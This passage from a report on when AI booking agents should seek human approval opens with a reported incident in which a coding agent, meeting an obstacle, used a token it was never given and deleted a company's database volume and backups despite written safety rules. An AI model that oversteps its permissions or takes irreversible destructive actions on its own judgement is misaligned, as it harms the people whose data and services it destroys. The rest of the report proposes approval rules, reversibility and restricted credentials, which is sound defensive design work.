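The deletion took nine seconds. Rental companies lost access to their reservations, and the disruption lasted about 30 hours. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data.

The agent found a way around an obstacle and continued without asking anyone, which is what a replanning layer is supposed to help it do. But nobody had given it permission to delete anything or to use that token. An airline agent could make the same kind of mistake if the booking system rejected its login and it found and used a supervisor's password from a shared folder. A layer that makes an agent more persistent could make such incidents more likely, unless something outside the agent limits the workarounds it can use.

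Written rules didn't prevent it. Crane said he had given the agent explicit safety rules, and Gizmodo quotes one that apparently forbade destructive or irreversible git commands. Git manages versions of code, so that rule, read literally, would not cover a storage volume. It is hard to write a list of forbidden actions that covers every way of doing damage.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, and that it should have asked first or found a nondestructive solution. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions against reading this as a confession, because a model produces such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation. The statement sensibly describes what should have happened, but it isn't good evidence of why the agent acted as it did, or that it would act differently next time.

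Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. One command could erase a volume without confirmation, along with its backups, which were stored on the same volume. Railway's website already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested by a program took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to those too.

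A person watching the screen could not have prevented the loss. Crane was at his computer, and he learned of it when people began texting him that systems were down. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that speed a pause button is nearly useless, so people have to make any decision before the command runs. Data & Society, a research institute, argues more generally that approval prompts and pause buttons work only if users can recognise a mistake and step in before its effects spread.

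### Rules for when to ask

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends stronger controls where the stakes are high, where an action is hard to reverse, and where the agent has broad abilities, such as choosing its own tools or remembering things between sessions. Its examples of irreversible actions include making payments, deleting data and sending messages.

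A simple calculation shows how stakes and reversibility affect the decision to ask a person. Let p be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, h the chance that a reviewer would notice, L the loss if it goes ahead, and c the cost of the review, including the delay. Asking is worthwhile if

p × h × L > c.

Suppose a cancellation has a 5% chance of being wrong, a reviewer would catch 80% of the mistakes, and each uncaught mistake costs $600. A review is then worth 0.05 × 0.80 × $600 = $24, so the airline should pay $6 for one. If the airline could restore a cancelled reservation for an hour, and a routine check would find the mistake in that time, the loss might fall to $20. The review would then be worth only $0.80. Making an action reversible, as Railway did, can therefore be better than asking someone to approve it.

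Nobody can estimate p well for an action that the agent has never taken before. For irreversible actions with high stakes, the airline should use a fixed rule instead of an estimate. The table gives one possible set of rules:

| Action | Stakes and reversibility | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Search for flights or read a policy | Low stakes, changes nothing | Act without asking |
| Place a temporary hold on seats | Low stakes, easy to undo | Act, with a limit on the number of holds |
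| Email the customer an itinerary | Moderate stakes, impossible to recall | Act if a program confirms that the details match the booking |
| Cancel a reservation and book the replacement | High stakes, hard to undo | Act only if the seats are on hold, the fare rule allows it and the customer has said yes; otherwise ask staff |
| Grant an exception to the fare rules | High stakes, requires judgement | Staff decide |
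| Use a password or permission from outside the task | Unknown stakes | Block the action and ask staff |

In the fourth row, the customer's approval keeps the customer in control of the trip even when no staff are involved. The airline can then reserve its staff for cases where a check fails or the rules don't give an answer.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions need not cause many interruptions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 20 actions per task would ask for approval about once every six tasks, instead of 20 times per task. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's coding sessions, 0.3% of actions matched a list of irreversible commands, or about one action every five sessions.

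The number depends on which actions the program recognises as irreversible. The list in the coding study included forced changes to a repository and commands that delete whole folders. Abdelwahab shows in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the PocketOS agent did its damage with an ordinary web request containing the instruction to delete a volume. A list of dangerous commands could easily miss such a request. It is safer to give the agent credentials that can't delete anything, and to keep more powerful ones where it can't find them.

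The agent's own judgement is a useful addition, but it shouldn't be the only trigger for involving a person. In a review of six fields, Rathnayake (2026) concludes that current agents often struggle to determine when to pause, change strategy or involve a person. Li and colleagues' executors had the same weakness and almost never handed back a blocked subgoal. The airline should let the agent ask for help whenever it is unsure, and have the program stop the agent whenever a fixed rule applies.

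Staff should see a revised plan if it changes something the customer or a supervisor approved, such as the price, the dates or the airline. A change of plan alone is not a good reason to escalate. In the coding sessions, how far an agent departed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code. Those later changes are only a rough sign of quality, but the result suggests that sending every revised plan to staff would mostly waste their time.

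When the agent asks a person for a decision, the message should let them decide without rereading the whole conversation. For a failed rebooking, it would state the decision needed, the options, the relevant fare rule, the current seat count and when it was looked up, and the deadline. The program should take these facts from the booking system and the log, and label the agent's recommendation as a recommendation.

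The airline also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Silence should never count as approval. The agent should keep the old reservation, place a hold on the best available seats if it can, and tell the customer when to expect a reply. If the hold is about to expire, the program should send the question to a second person.
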